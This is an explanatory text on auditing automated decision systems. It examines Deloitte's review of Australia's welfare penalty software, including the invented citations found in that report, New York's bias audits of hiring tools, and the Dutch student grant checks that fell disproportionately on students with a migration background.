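An audit can go out of date when a model is retrained or when people change how they use it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2018 study of judges in Kentucky who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back to their earlier habits. A test in the tool's first month would have given a misleading picture of the judges' later behaviour.

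Under the PCAOB's standard, auditors get better evidence by testing over a longer period and closer to the reporting date. If they test in September and report as of December, they have to decide what extra work to do to cover the months between. When the risk is low, asking staff whether anything has changed may be enough, but that would be a weak test for a model the agency had retrained in November.

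Auditors can also test the controls over changes to an AI system. BDO's *Artificial Intelligence*, guidance from an accounting firm, recommends extending the usual IT controls (access, program changes, operations and development) to the additional components that AI systems use. At the agency these would include the training data and the score above which the model flags an application. An auditor could then check that nobody altered either without approval and testing. An agency that managed its last six changes carefully will probably manage the next one carefully too, but this does not show that the next model will perform well.

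Continuous monitoring addresses the gap more directly. Software tracks measures such as review times, override rates and successful appeals, and alerts someone when they move outside set limits. KPMG presents this as a replacement for checks at a single point in time. Monitoring costs money every month, and someone with authority has to act on the alerts. If the agency runs it, it is another control that an auditor must test, and an auditor who designs and runs it for the agency creates a self-review threat. Staff can also adapt to it. For example, if a review under two minutes triggers an alert, a caseworker can leave the file open while doing something else.

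### Agents that act differently each time

Auditors have traditionally needed less evidence for automated controls than for manual ones, because a fixed rule produces the same output from the same input. If it works once and nobody can change it without permission, it should work again. The PCAOB's standard still treats automated controls as generally lower risk if the IT controls around them are effective.

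AI agents don't fit this assumption well. KPMG's Belgian firm warns internal auditors that a language model's output may vary with the context, the prompt and the user's behaviour, and that agents can make their own decisions and adjust to changing conditions. It recommends combining tests of controls with tests of the model itself, such as checks for bias and for stability under different conditions.

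Suppose the agency replaces its caseworkers with an agent that gathers documents, emails applicants and closes files. The agent skips a necessary document in 2% of runs on one kind of application. One test run on that kind of application has a 2% chance of revealing the error, and 20 runs have a 33% chance. The auditor would need about 150 runs for a 95% chance, and those runs would cover only that kind of application.

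*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that people who oversee such a system need a record of its actions rather than its predictions. For the agency's agent, the log should show which documents it opened, whom it emailed and what it changed, because a final score would not reveal that the agent had skipped a document.

Repeating the control is also weaker evidence when an AI agent performs it. If the agent refuses an application on the first run and approves it on the second, the auditor knows the agent is inconsistent but not which decision was right. If it refuses both times, it may have made the same mistake twice. Someone still has to read the application and decide whether the person was entitled to the money.

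## Checking automated rules against the law: Deloitte's review of Australian welfare penalties

Since July 2018, Australia has used an automated system, the Targeted Compliance Framework, to penalise jobseekers who miss appointments or fail to meet other requirements. The software applies rules written by people and uses no machine learning. Such a system is more consistent than an AI agent, but it repeats every mistake in its rules, and for five years some of the Framework's rules were wrong. Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Final Report* (2025) describes a six-month attempt to check the software against the law.

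### Demerits, zones and penalties

Australians on unemployment payments have "mutual obligations", such as applying for jobs and attending interviews or training. Outsourced employment services, called providers, record whether people meet these obligations. The IT system of the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) then works out the consequences, and another agency, Services Australia, makes the payments.

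Everyone starts in a green zone. A person who misses a requirement may have to wait for a suspended payment, and without a valid reason also receives a demerit and moves to a warning zone. Demerits expire after six months. A person with three demerits must have an interview about whether they can meet their requirements, and a person with five must have a fuller capability assessment. If both reviews find the requirements suitable, the person enters the penalty zone, where each further failure costs more:

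| Failure in the penalty zone | Penalty |
|---|---|
| First | Loss of one week's payment |
| Second | Loss of two weeks' payment |
| Third | Cancellation, with a four-week wait and a new application |

Three months without a failure returns the person to the green zone.

In late 2024, about 641,000 people a month had obligations under the framework. Deloitte found that about 195,000 of them faced a payment suspension in the last quarter of that year, and almost as many received a demerit. Suspensions are temporary, but a person may miss a rent payment during one.

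### What the department asked for

By December 2024, the department had found three incidents in which the system wrongly penalised people. It had also paused two kinds of cancellation because of legal concerns. It hired Deloitte that month. Johnson (2025), in *Deloitte to part repay government over dodgy AI report*, puts the fee at A$440,000. The review covered the period since the framework's launch in 2018. Deloitte completed a short statement in June 2025 and the full report in July, and the department published both in August.

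The scope had five items:

1. whether the policy, rules and IT system delivered the framework in line with the law and government policy;
2. which serious risks needed urgent action;
3. how the IT system compared with other large public systems;
4. whether governance and internal checks were adequate;
5. what the department should change.

Deloitte's team read legislation, policies and lists of known defects. They interviewed the department's technical, policy and assurance staff, inspected the code and its tests, and examined a sample of cases. They also consulted academics and a reference group of outside stakeholders.

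The published method does not list interviews with people who had lost payments. It mentions consulting "system users", which could mean providers' staff as well as jobseekers. Case records are a partial substitute, since they can show when a payment stopped but may not show that the person had spent an hour trying to phone the provider.

The team also had no access to live system data, according to Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025). It therefore could not independently search current records for other people the system had wrongly penalised.

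### Following a rule from the statute to the code

Deloitte's main method was to trace rules in both directions through four layers: the statute, the policy that interprets it, the business rule that specifies what programmers should build, and the code. Tracing from a legal requirement to the code reveals requirements that programmers left out, and tracing from the code back to the law reveals penalties that nobody authorised.

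Cancellation for persistent failures shows how this works. The wording of the business rule below is invented, but Deloitte found the same gap in the real system.

| Layer | Content |
|---|---|
| Statute | The department's secretary, its most senior official, or a delegate must be satisfied that the failures meet the legal test |
| Policy | An official considers the case before a cancellation |
| Business rule | "After the third failure in the penalty zone, cancel the payment" |
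| Code | Sends the cancellation to Services Australia |

The official's judgement appears in the second layer but not in the third. A programmer who received only the business rule could not tell that anything was missing.

Deloitte compared 368 business rules with the code and sorted them into four groups:

| Result | Rules | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fully met: clear basis in law or policy, and present in the code as specified | 83 | 23% |
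| Partially met: incomplete in the code, or only partly supported by law or policy | 192 | 52% |
| Not met: no support in law or policy, or not found in the system | 62 | 17% |
| No evidence either way | 31 | 8% |

The department's lists mixed rules about people with rules that only kept the software running, such as an instruction to retry a failed connection, which needs no basis in social security law. The 77% figure is therefore not the share of rules that were unlawful. Deloitte also warned that the sorting was subjective because there was so little documentation to trace. But some of the rules outside the first group were legal requirements, and Deloitte found no evidence that the department met them in some other way.

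The missing documentation was itself a serious finding. When someone complained, staff had to work backwards through the software to find out how it had reached the decision. A court, a tribunal or the person who had lost the money would have had the same difficulty.

### Why the software could pass its tests

The three incidents affected at least 1,326 people. The department had identified all of them before Deloitte started.

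| Discovered | What went wrong | People affected |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Two flaws, present since 2018, caused demerits, suspensions and cancellations with no basis in law or policy | 1,165 |
| February 2024 | A repair to the first problem introduced another error, which caused more wrongful penalties | 73 |
| May 2024 | The system moved people towards penalties although their fifth demerit no longer stood and their capability assessment was unfinished | 88 |

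The department called these "IT defects". Deloitte objected to the term because, in the first and third incidents, the code worked as its designers intended, but the designers had mistranslated the policy when they built the system. This finding made Deloitte more confident that the software was technically stable and less confident in the rules it applied.

A simplified version of the third incident shows why ordinary testing could miss the problem. Suppose the specification reads, "When a person receives a fifth demerit, begin the move to the penalty zone." A tester creates an imaginary jobseeker, adds a fifth demerit and checks that the move begins. It does, so the test passes every time. A tester who worked from the policy would also remove the fifth demerit while the assessment was pending and check that the move stopped. That second test would fail, because the move would continue.

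Regression tests, which check that a change has not disturbed existing behaviour, have the same weakness because a flaw present since launch counts as existing behaviour. They had a better chance of catching the February 2024 error, which a repair introduced, but the department did not apply its testing procedures consistently. Automated tests covered less than half of the code in one of the main compliance components.

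The department could also have searched its records for errors. Someone who meets every requirement for three months should leave the penalty zone, so a search for people who had done so but were still in the zone would have produced a list of cases to investigate. This outcome test would not have required anyone to understand the code. Deloitte found that the system had no automatic check for people who stayed in the zone too long.

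Complaints might also have alerted the department to problems, but it recorded them and dealt with them one at a time, without analysing them for patterns. One interviewee said that staff noticed problems "when one record looks odd". The same person said there were about 9,000 non-compliance decisions a day, so it is not surprising that the first two flaws survived for five years.

### Cancellations without a human decision

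The law requires an official to exercise judgement before imposing some penalties, including on whether the person had a reasonable excuse. Staff repeatedly showed Deloitte documents that described human involvement as a safeguard. Deloitte asked for records of these human decisions but received none, and interviewees did not know of any. An internal document listed 41 key decisions in the process. A computer program made 30 of them alone and strongly influenced seven more, and people mainly made the other four themselves.

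Between April 2022 and July 2024, the system cancelled payments for persistent failures with no record that an official had considered the cases. Some senior officials responsible for the framework still did not know about the problem in May 2025, although the secretary had already discussed it publicly. An auditor who had relied on the policy documents would have reported a safeguard that was apparently not applied in practice.

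The secretary paused these cancellations in July 2024. On 24 September, the department also paused cancellations for people who had not re-engaged with their provider within four weeks. The system still cancelled another 45 people's payments for that reason between October and December. The department blamed errors in its internal processes and introduced daily manual checks. Deloitte's first urgent recommendation was to stop the system from sending Services Australia any kind of cancellation that officials had paused. The secretary paused two more kinds of penalty in March 2025.

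The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, also records the 45 cancellations in *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*. The report's subtitle is "when the law is changed but the system isn't".

### A statement of assurance that gives no assurance

Deloitte concluded that "assurance cannot be provided" about the IT system's decisions, the rules behind them or the department's oversight. The document is called a Statement of Assurance, but on its second page Deloitte describes the work as advisory and says it did not follow Australian assurance standards, so "no opinions or conclusions under these standards are expressed".

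Deloitte's wording also blurs the line between declining to reach a conclusion and reaching an adverse one. "Cannot be provided" suggests a lack of evidence, but the full report rates three of the five scope items "Not effective", which sounds adverse. The evidence supports an adverse conclusion, at least for the missing human decisions. Deloitte also wrote the review solely for the government and accepted no duty of care to anyone else, including a jobseeker who wanted to use it in an appeal.

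Deloitte did not assess whether individual decisions were legally valid. It could report that the software skipped a step required by law, but it could not tell a particular person that the department had acted unlawfully and owed them money. This is a reasonable limit for a consultancy that was not giving legal advice, but it meant the review did not address what people who had lost payments most needed to know.

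The review did not examine in detail how providers applied the rules, although the Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS), which represents welfare organisations, had found that providers started more than 85% of penalties and suspensions. Interviewees told Deloitte that some providers reported people for behaviour that others handled informally. In *Second damning report in two weeks*, the Antipoverty Centre complained that these concerns had not received enough scrutiny.

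One interviewee also gave anecdotal evidence that First Nations people might face harsher treatment, and pointed to high complaint rates among Indigenous men. Deloitte did not have the data to test this and recommended a separate investigation. In an October 2026 joint statement published by the Antipoverty Centre, *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, the head of the National Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Legal Services said that 46% of people who unlawfully lost payments between April 2022 and July 2024 were Indigenous. The figure alone does not establish the cause, which would require comparing Indigenous and other jobseekers with similar records. But a review of a penalty system should have included this kind of basic count, and the department would have had to supply the data.

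Deloitte was less critical of the number of errors. It calculated a detected error rate of less than 0.01%, compared this with rates of 5% to 6.5% for people who process data by hand, and concluded that the errors did not justify suspending the whole framework. There are several problems with this comparison:

- The rate is below 0.01% only if each person counts as a new case every month for five years. The 1,326 people are about 0.2% of one month's caseload.
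- Most people in the caseload faced no penalty in a given month. A fairer comparison would divide wrongful penalties by all penalties.
- The sources for the human error rate include research on spreadsheets, where a mistake may be a mistyped number and nobody loses a payment.
- The 1,326 are only the people the department found, and Deloitte itself had concluded that the department was not looking systematically.
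- The count covers the three incidents. It leaves out people whose payments the system cancelled as designed, but without the human decision that the law required.

The error rate was not a good reason to keep the framework running, but there may have been others, since Deloitte noted that the department had a legal duty to deliver it.

### Invented sources in the report

On 22 August 2025, eight days after publication, a journalist from the *Australian Financial Review* sent the department a list of errors that a welfare academic had found in the report. According to correspondence that DEWR released, Deloitte had attributed two books to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed. An article attributed to Carolyn Adams did not appear to exist either. Deloitte had also cited a real article by Terry Carney under the wrong title and used it to support a recommendation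 about software architecture, although Carney was writing about automation and the conditions attached to welfare.

The report also contained an invented quotation from a court case, as Johnson reported. In that case, Deanna Amato successfully challenged a debt under Robodebt, an earlier scheme that calculated welfare debts automatically. The fabrication was embarrassing because Deloitte cited the case to show that automated decisions need a sound basis in law and evidence.

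Deloitte explained in a letter, which the Department of Finance later released, that staff had used ChatGPT and MyAssist, the firm's own AI tool, to complete and format citations and to shorten a summary of the Amato case. They had checked the results but missed some errors. DEWR had agreed to a different use of AI, in which a tool based on one of OpenAI's GPT models helped to analyse the code.

Deloitte also claimed in the letter that it had told DEWR what caused the errors. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at DEWR, replied that no one had ever told the department that AI was responsible. She noted that Deloitte had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI, and asked it to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the reported fee.

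Deloitte delivered corrected documents on 26 September, and the department published them a week later. In the new version, Deloitte disclosed the AI tool used on the code, but its note about the corrections did not mention that AI had contributed to the errors. DEWR (2025) described the changes as "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes", although Deloitte had also revised its account of the Amato case. The department confirmed that Deloitte had agreed to refund part of its fee. Barbara Pocock, a Greens senator, wanted the firm to return all of it. In an apology to the secretary on 14 October, Deloitte (2025) admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

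DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2026), the report's web page, records further corrections in February 2026. The September version still had an arithmetic error. Deloitte had calculated a monthly average by dividing a quarter's suspensions by four rather than three, which gave 48,667 instead of about 64,900.

### Which findings survive

Deloitte maintained that the corrections did not affect its findings. The claim is convincing for the findings that other sources support. The figure of 1,326 people comes from the secretary's statement to Parliament, and the 45 later cancellations appear in the department's published data and the Ombudsman's report. The Ombudsman also investigated the missing human decisions. Shortly before Deloitte's report came out, the Ombudsman found that cancellations under the framework had not been lawful, according to Austaxpolicy's *Final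 report targeted compliance framework assurance review*.

The parts of the review that rely on published literature, including Deloitte's account of good practice in regulation and its comparison with other countries, deserve more caution. InnovationAus' *Australia's automated compliance tech a global outlier* cited the review as saying that New Zealand, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden did not rely on a high degree of automation. That may well be true, but a careful reader would now look up the sources before relying on it.

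Deloitte's general finding on tracing rules to the law is well supported, because staff from several parts of the department confirmed that nobody had documented the links between the law and the code. The individual ratings of the 368 rules are harder to judge. Deloitte describes the mapping as manual, but it used the agreed AI tool to help assess whether the code matched the requirements. When it admitted that its staff had missed some AI errors, it did not distinguish that tool from the ones used on citations. Anyone with a library catalogue can check a citation, but checking a rating requires access to the code.

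The false citations came to light because the department published the review. A private version might have kept its invented books indefinitely.

### The return of cancellations in 2026

The number of people the framework wronged is still in dispute. Economic Justice Australia, which represents community legal centres, estimates that about 310,000 people had payments cancelled illegally. This is more than 200 times Deloitte's figure, partly because Deloitte counted people affected by the three incidents, while Economic Justice Australia counted cancellations it considers unlawful. A cancellation can lack legal authority even when the software works as designed.

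On 19 October 2026, the secretary announced that cancellations would resume a week later. The Antipoverty Centre, ACOSS, Economic Justice Australia and two other organisations said in their joint statement that the department had not adequately shown how it would prevent unfair and unlawful decisions. They noted that it had cancelled more than 80,000 payments under these rules in a single year before the pause, and called for full back-pay and compensation for everyone affected by unlawful decisions. These groups oppose all compulsory activities for people on welfare, so they would probably have objected to any restart. But they also sit on the department's reference group for the framework, and say the department has not satisfactorily answered their questions about the law.

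Payment suspensions had continued throughout the pause.

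## Comparing selection rates between groups: New York hiring tools and Dutch student grants

Deloitte could not say whether Australia's welfare penalties fell more heavily on Indigenous jobseekers, because it lacked the data to compare groups. An auditor who has the data can run the simplest kind of outcome test, which compares how often a system selects people from each group. New York City requires this test for some hiring software. In the Netherlands, two sets of investigators applied it to the same checks on student grants. One found a moderate disparity and the other a very large one, mainly because they had different information about who the students were.

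### The impact ratio and the 80% rule

An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by another's. When selection is a benefit, such as being hired, the auditor normally divides each group's rate by the rate of the most successful group. Suppose 300 men and 200 women apply to a company, which hires 60 of the men and 30 of the women:

selection rate for men = 60 ÷ 300 = 20%

selection rate for women = 30 ÷ 200 = 15%

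impact ratio for women = 15% ÷ 20% = 0.75

Under the 80% rule, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign that the selection may disadvantage a group. American government agencies have used the rule since 1978 as a first check on hiring. It is only a rule of thumb, because a company may have a lawful reason for a ratio of 0.75, and a court may find discrimination at 0.9.

When selection is a burden, the auditor has to turn the ratio round. Suppose a benefits agency investigates 3% of households with a migration background and 2% of all others. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 1.5, which is far above 0.8 and looks like a pass, although the first group is worse off. The auditor should instead divide the lower rate by the higher one:

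impact ratio for being investigated = 2% ÷ 3% = 0.67

The same figures can pass the test if an auditor treats not being investigated as a benefit. The agency did not investigate 97% of the first group and 98% of the second, and 97% ÷ 98% is 0.99. Both calculations are correct, but when investigations are rare, almost everyone in every group avoids them, so the second ratio will always be close to 1. A reader of an audit report should check which event the auditor counted.

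With small groups, a single decision can change whether a system passes the four-fifths rule. If a company hires 10 of 20 men and 7 of 20 women, the ratio is 0.7, and hiring one more woman would raise it to 0.8, the minimum for passing. With large groups, the rule can be too lenient. If an employer accepts 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,500 of 10,000 women, the ratio of 0.9 passes, but chance would almost never produce a gap of 500 people. Auditors therefore often add a significance test, which estimates how likely such a gap would be if the system treated both groups alike.

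The ratio also ignores whether the company rejected qualified people or the agency investigated honest ones, which auditors test with measures that compare errors.

### What New York requires an auditor to calculate

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. It covers software that scores or sorts candidates for jobs or promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

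The auditor calculates impact ratios for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. If the tool accepts or rejects candidates, the auditor compares the groups' acceptance rates. If it scores them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median.

The median may have little to do with how an employer uses the scores. Suppose 100 men and 100 women take a test, and 52 of the men and 48 of the women score above the median. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.92, and the published audit would contain this figure. But if the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers, and they are eight men and two women, the ratio for interviews is 0.25.

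The required calculation leaves out several other things that matter to applicants:

- It does not cover age or disability, although a timed game or a recorded interview could disadvantage older or disabled applicants.
- It covers what the tool did. The employer's later choices among the candidates who passed are outside it.
- People whose sex or ethnicity nobody recorded do not enter the ratios. The summary gives only their number.
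- The auditor may leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data.
- Several employers can pool their data, so a poor result at one of them may disappear into the average.

Local Law 144 also sets no pass mark, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and go on using the tool without breaking that law. Other laws against discrimination still apply, and the published figure could help a rejected applicant's lawyer, which gives employers a reason to avoid publishing a ratio that low.

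### Employers decide whether the law covers them

Local Law 144 applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The city's rules interpret this narrowly, covering a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it override other conclusions, including a person's. Employers decide for themselves whether a tool meets this test and do not have to publish the decision. An employer can skip the audit if it concludes that its recruiters treat the score as one factor among many. Britain's data protection regulator has found that employers can be wrong about how their recruiters use a score.

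In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers, more than 95% of them, did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used a covered tool, and others may have decided that theirs was not covered. The study's title refers to the fact that an outsider cannot tell these cases apart from a violation.

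Nearly all of the audits the students found reported ratios above 0.8. Hiring tools may be mostly fair by this measure, but an employer that saw a bad result could also stop using the tool, or decide that the law did not apply, without publishing the audit. The published ratios are therefore weak evidence about the tools that employers use without publishing an audit.

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners about the law and concluded that it had failed to create an effective system of audits. The law did not clearly define which tools it covered or who counted as an independent auditor, so auditors, software vendors and employers had largely settled these questions among themselves.

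The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported that the department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years. Applicants may have had trouble complaining, since three quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department. The department had also checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

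Some of those 17 possible violations might have an innocent explanation, but the gap between one and 17 suggests that the department was not looking closely. Complaints are also a poor guide, since rejected applicants rarely know that software scored them.

### How Dutch officials chose which students to visit

Dutch students who live away from their parents can receive a larger grant than those who live at home. Before 2015 the difference could reach about €2,000 a year. Some students registered at the address of a relative or friend while still living with their parents. The education agency DUO began a programme of home visits in 2012 to catch them.

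DUO chose the students in two steps. Software first gave every student a risk score based on three characteristics:

- Age: younger students scored higher.
- Type of education: vocational students scored highest, students at universities of applied sciences came next and university students scored lowest.
- Distance from parents: the closer a student lived to them, the higher the score.

A member of staff then worked down the list from the highest score, gathered more information about each student and decided who would get a visit. Staff normally skipped students in shared student houses, couples, students with children and residents of care institutions. They looked for signs such as registration with a relative or too many people for the size of the home.

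Inspectors visited the chosen students, and DUO staff decided from their reports whether each student lived at the address. If not, DUO reduced the grant, reclaimed the difference and could add a fine. About 26,800 students had a visit between 2012 and 2023, according to *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap, 2024), a letter from the education minister to parliament. Inspectors found misuse in roughly a third of the cases.

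Like Australia's penalty system, the profile used fixed rules and no machine learning. It did not include nationality or ethnic origin, so education ministry officials who checked its characteristics in 2017 concluded that it could not discriminate. They did not count who got the visits.

### What PwC established about the profile

After journalists reported in June 2023 that DUO's checks mostly affected students with a migration background, DUO stopped using the profile and switched to random checks. The ministry hired PwC to investigate. The firm studied about 3,500 documents and held 52 interviews, mostly with current and former staff of DUO and the ministry. Its breakdown of interviewees also includes inspectors and investigators, but no students.

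PwC's *Onderzoek misbruik uitwonendenbeurs* (2024) is advisory work. PwC states that no accountants prepared it and that the firm assumed the information it received was correct and complete. The firm wrote for the ministry alone and accepted no liability to anyone else. It did not judge whether the checks were lawful or examine individual students' files.

Within those limits, PwC made a strong case that nobody had properly justified the profile. It found no analysis of misuse risks that could have led to the three characteristics. Officials from several agencies had put the profile together in a workshop, using their experience and the data DUO had available. In 2010 they tried it out with visits to about 80 addresses and judged for themselves whether the results made sense. No internal or external expert formally validated it.

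The weaknesses continued after the launch. A few employees handled every important step, from choosing students to cutting their grants, and colleagues checked one another's work only when someone felt the need. The instructions for choosing students listed criteria without explaining them, and PwC could not reproduce the choices. DUO's yearly reports to the ministry were mostly about money, and the main features of the process never changed.

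The interviews and documents also showed that officials had received warnings. In February 2010, two years before the programme began, they knew that the draft criteria mostly picked out vocational students whose surnames did not sound Dutch. A handover document that June noted that misuse seemed more common among minority groups, but that sentence was missing from the version circulated later that month. In 2013, DUO's team recorded "a certain bias" in the inspectors' reports. In 2022, the agency suggested that an outside party look for unconscious bias, but PwC found no sign that anyone did.

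The documents show that officials had a chance to notice the disparity and that nobody had carried out validation that might have caught it. A comparison of selection rates could not have uncovered either fact, because it shows only that a disparity exists.

### PwC's neighbourhood comparison

PwC also tried to measure the disparity but could not get data on the students' own origins in time. It therefore used each student's postcode to look up the share of residents with a migration background in the neighbourhood. It counted students in neighbourhoods where this share was at least 40%, about a quarter of the total, as the minority group and all other students as the majority group. Changing the threshold to between 30% and 50% did not alter the results.

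Because a home visit is a burden, PwC inverted the ratio, dividing the majority group's selection rate by the minority group's. It calculated this ratio for three stages of the process, using data from 2014 and from 2017 to 2022.

At the first stage, the risk score, the ratio fell below 0.8 in three of the seven years (2014, 2017 and 2022). At the second stage, where staff chose whom to visit, it fell below 0.8 every year. In 2017, for example, 40% of the students staff chose lived in the minority neighbourhoods, compared with 31% of those they passed over. Staff chose 36% of the students they considered that year, so these figures imply a ratio of about 0.78.

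At the third stage, the decision after the visit, PwC calculated 0.64 for 2014 and 0.80 for 2017. In most other years, students from the minority neighbourhoods were, if anything, slightly less likely to lose their grant than other visited students. PwC therefore located the problem mainly in the second stage, where people, not software, made the choice.

DUO had also made random checks in 2014 and 2017, and PwC used them as a further test. Staff had studied each of these students' files as they would in an ordinary check. Among students whom the profile would have sent to them, they marked 71 of 110 from the majority neighbourhoods for a visit and 31 of 36 from the minority neighbourhoods:

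71 ÷ 110 = 65%, 31 ÷ 36 = 86%, and 65% ÷ 86% = 0.75

If staff had marked 29 of the 36 students instead of 31, the ratio would have been 0.80. A result this sensitive to two decisions would be weak evidence on its own, but it fits the pattern in the much larger yearly data.

PwC concluded that it was plausible that DUO had checked students from the minority neighbourhoods more often than the profile justified. The firm chose the word "plausible" because it had compared neighbourhoods rather than people. In the letter of 1 March 2024, the education minister concluded from PwC's findings that indirect discrimination had taken place and apologised on behalf of the government. Indirect discrimination means that a seemingly neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without an objective justification.

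### How a proxy can hide a disparity

Neighbourhood served as a proxy for a student's own migration background. Many students in PwC's minority group had no such background, and some in the majority group did. This mixing brings the two groups' selection rates closer together.

An invented example shows how much difference this can make. Suppose an agency checks 2% of students without a migration background and 3% of students with one. The true ratio is 2% ÷ 3%, or 0.67, which fails the 80% rule. The auditor does not know any student's background, so they compare two groups of neighbourhoods instead. Students with a migration background make up 15% of the first group and 60% of the second.

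| | First group of neighbourhoods | Second group of neighbourhoods |
|---|---|---|
| Students without a migration background | 85%, checked at a rate of 2% | 40%, checked at a rate of 2% |
| Students with a migration background | 15%, checked at a rate of 3% | 60%, checked at a rate of 3% |
| Rate the auditor sees | 0.85 × 2% + 0.15 × 3% = 2.15% | 0.40 × 2% + 0.60 × 3% = 2.60% |

The observed ratio is 2.15% ÷ 2.60%, or 0.83. The auditor would calculate this correctly and report that the system passes.

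A very large disparity would still be visible, but it would look smaller than it was. If the agency checked students with a migration background six times as often as others, the true ratio would be 0.17, but the auditor would measure 0.44 in the same neighbourhoods. Failing a test on a proxy like this one is therefore much stronger evidence of a disparity than passing is evidence that there is none.

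The example assumes that where a student lives does not affect selection once the student's background is accounted for. If officials also preferred certain neighbourhoods, the comparison would include that preference and could overstate the disparity between people. PwC's method also assumed that students resembled the other residents of their neighbourhood, but a street with many migrant families may contain a large student house whose residents nearly all have Dutch parents.

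### What the students' own origins revealed

DUO had separately hired Algorithm Audit, a non-profit that tests algorithms for bias. Algorithm Audit's first report, in February 2024, had the same gap as PwC's. The non-profit then obtained figures from Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, which could link DUO's records to the countries where students and their parents were born. In May 2024, about three months after PwC had finished, the office supplied only group totals, covering more than 300,000 students.

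Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) compares students of Dutch origin with students of non-European background, who were born outside Europe or have at least one parent who was. In 2014 the second group made up 22% of the 248,650 students with the larger grant but 63% of the 2,810 who had a home visit.

Compared with students of Dutch origin, they were:

- 2.0 times as likely to get a high risk score;
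- 6.2 times as likely to be chosen for a visit;
- 3.0 times as likely to get a visit that found no misuse.

The reciprocals of these figures are impact ratios of 0.50, 0.16 and 0.33. The first two figures are cumulative and come from successive steps of one process, so the 6.2 includes the effect of the risk score. But staff made the disparity larger. Among students with a high score, staff were 5.5 times as likely to choose those of non-European background.

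The table compares these results with PwC's. The comparison is approximate because the two studies defined the stages slightly differently. The last row of origin figures, derived from Algorithm Audit's counts, compares students of non-European background with all other students.

| Stage | PwC, by neighbourhood, 2014 | By students' origins, 2014 | PwC, by neighbourhood, 2019 | By students' origins, 2019 |
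|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk score | Below 0.8 | 0.50 | Not below 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Chosen for a visit, among those with a high score | Below 0.8 | 0.18 | Below 0.8 | 0.28 |
| Misuse found after a visit | 0.64 | 0.28 | No significant difference | 0.63 |

The two methods disagree most in the bottom row. In 2014, DUO found misuse in about 60% of visits to students of non-European background and 17% of visits to everyone else. In 2019, the figures were 51% and 32%. The neighbourhood comparison had suggested that the disparity mostly ended once an inspector visited, but the comparison by origin shows that it continued into the results of the visits.

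These counts do not prove that inspectors were prejudiced. Staff may have chosen students of non-European background whose circumstances were more suspicious, the groups may have differed in how often they broke the rules, or inspectors may have judged similar homes differently. Algorithm Audit could not separate these explanations, and there were too few random checks to show how common misuse was in each group. It found that a group which gets more visits will also account for more of the proven cases, however its members behave. Officials who look only at proven cases may then conclude that they were right to focus on that group.

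In 2019, students born in the Netherlands to a non-European parent were still overrepresented in the highest risk categories, although the 1.1 in the top row seems to show little bias in the profile. By then new university students no longer received the grant, so vocational students made up most of the total. Many of the migrants among them had parents with no known address. The software could not calculate a distance for these students and put them in a category of unknown risk, which lowered the share of the whole group with a high score.

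Students could then object to DUO's decision. In 2014, 85% of those who objected had a non-European background, but DUO upheld objections equally often regardless of the student's origin. An auditor who examined only the objections procedure would have found it fair.

### How three neutral characteristics produced the disparity

With national statistics, Algorithm Audit could also test each of the profile's characteristics separately. Two were proxies for a non-European background, and the third was weakly associated in the opposite direction.

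| Characteristic | Who got a higher score | Students of non-European background |
|---|---|---|
| Type of education | Vocational students | 63% at the lowest vocational levels and 13% at universities in 2014 |
| Distance from parents | Those who lived close by | 42% to 44% of those within a kilometre, and 11% of those more than 50 kilometres away in 2014 |
| Age | Younger students | 43% of those aged 25 or over in 2014, about twice their share of all students |

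Older students got lower scores, so age reduced the disparity, but not by enough to cancel the effects of education and distance. PwC had suspected both factors before their effects were measured. It cited research that the adult children of Turkish-Dutch and Moroccan-Dutch parents tend to live closer to the family home.

*Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), Algorithm Audit's first report, found that students registered at no measurable distance from their parents had on average 3.7 times the usual risk score in 2014, but 8.3 times the average chance of a visit. The likely reason is that distance counted twice. The software moved these students up the list, and employees were then instructed to look for students who lived near their parents. Passing over student houses may have further widened the gap between students with and without a migration background, since PwC notes that students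 without one are overrepresented in those houses.

### Whether DUO could justify the difference

DUO had an argument for the profile, because random checks found misuse in 3.6% of cases in 2014, while the normal process found it in 38.9%. At those rates, a thousand random visits would disturb 964 honest students, compared with 611 for a thousand ordinary visits. Officials who knew about the low result of the random checks took it as proof that the process worked. The minister also rejected permanent random checks, arguing that they find relatively little misuse and bother more honest students. He wanted a new risk-based method with proper validation.

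This is a serious argument for the process as a whole, but it does not show that each characteristic helped. A disparity needs a reason for the particular rule that causes it. Algorithm Audit tested the three characteristics on students chosen at random, without the profile. Age had no reliable link with misuse. Education had one in 2014 but not in 2017, which Algorithm Audit considered too inconsistent to use. Only distance had a consistent link, and only for certain distances. The two rounds of checks covered 680 students and found few cases of misuse, so a larger sample might have changed these results.

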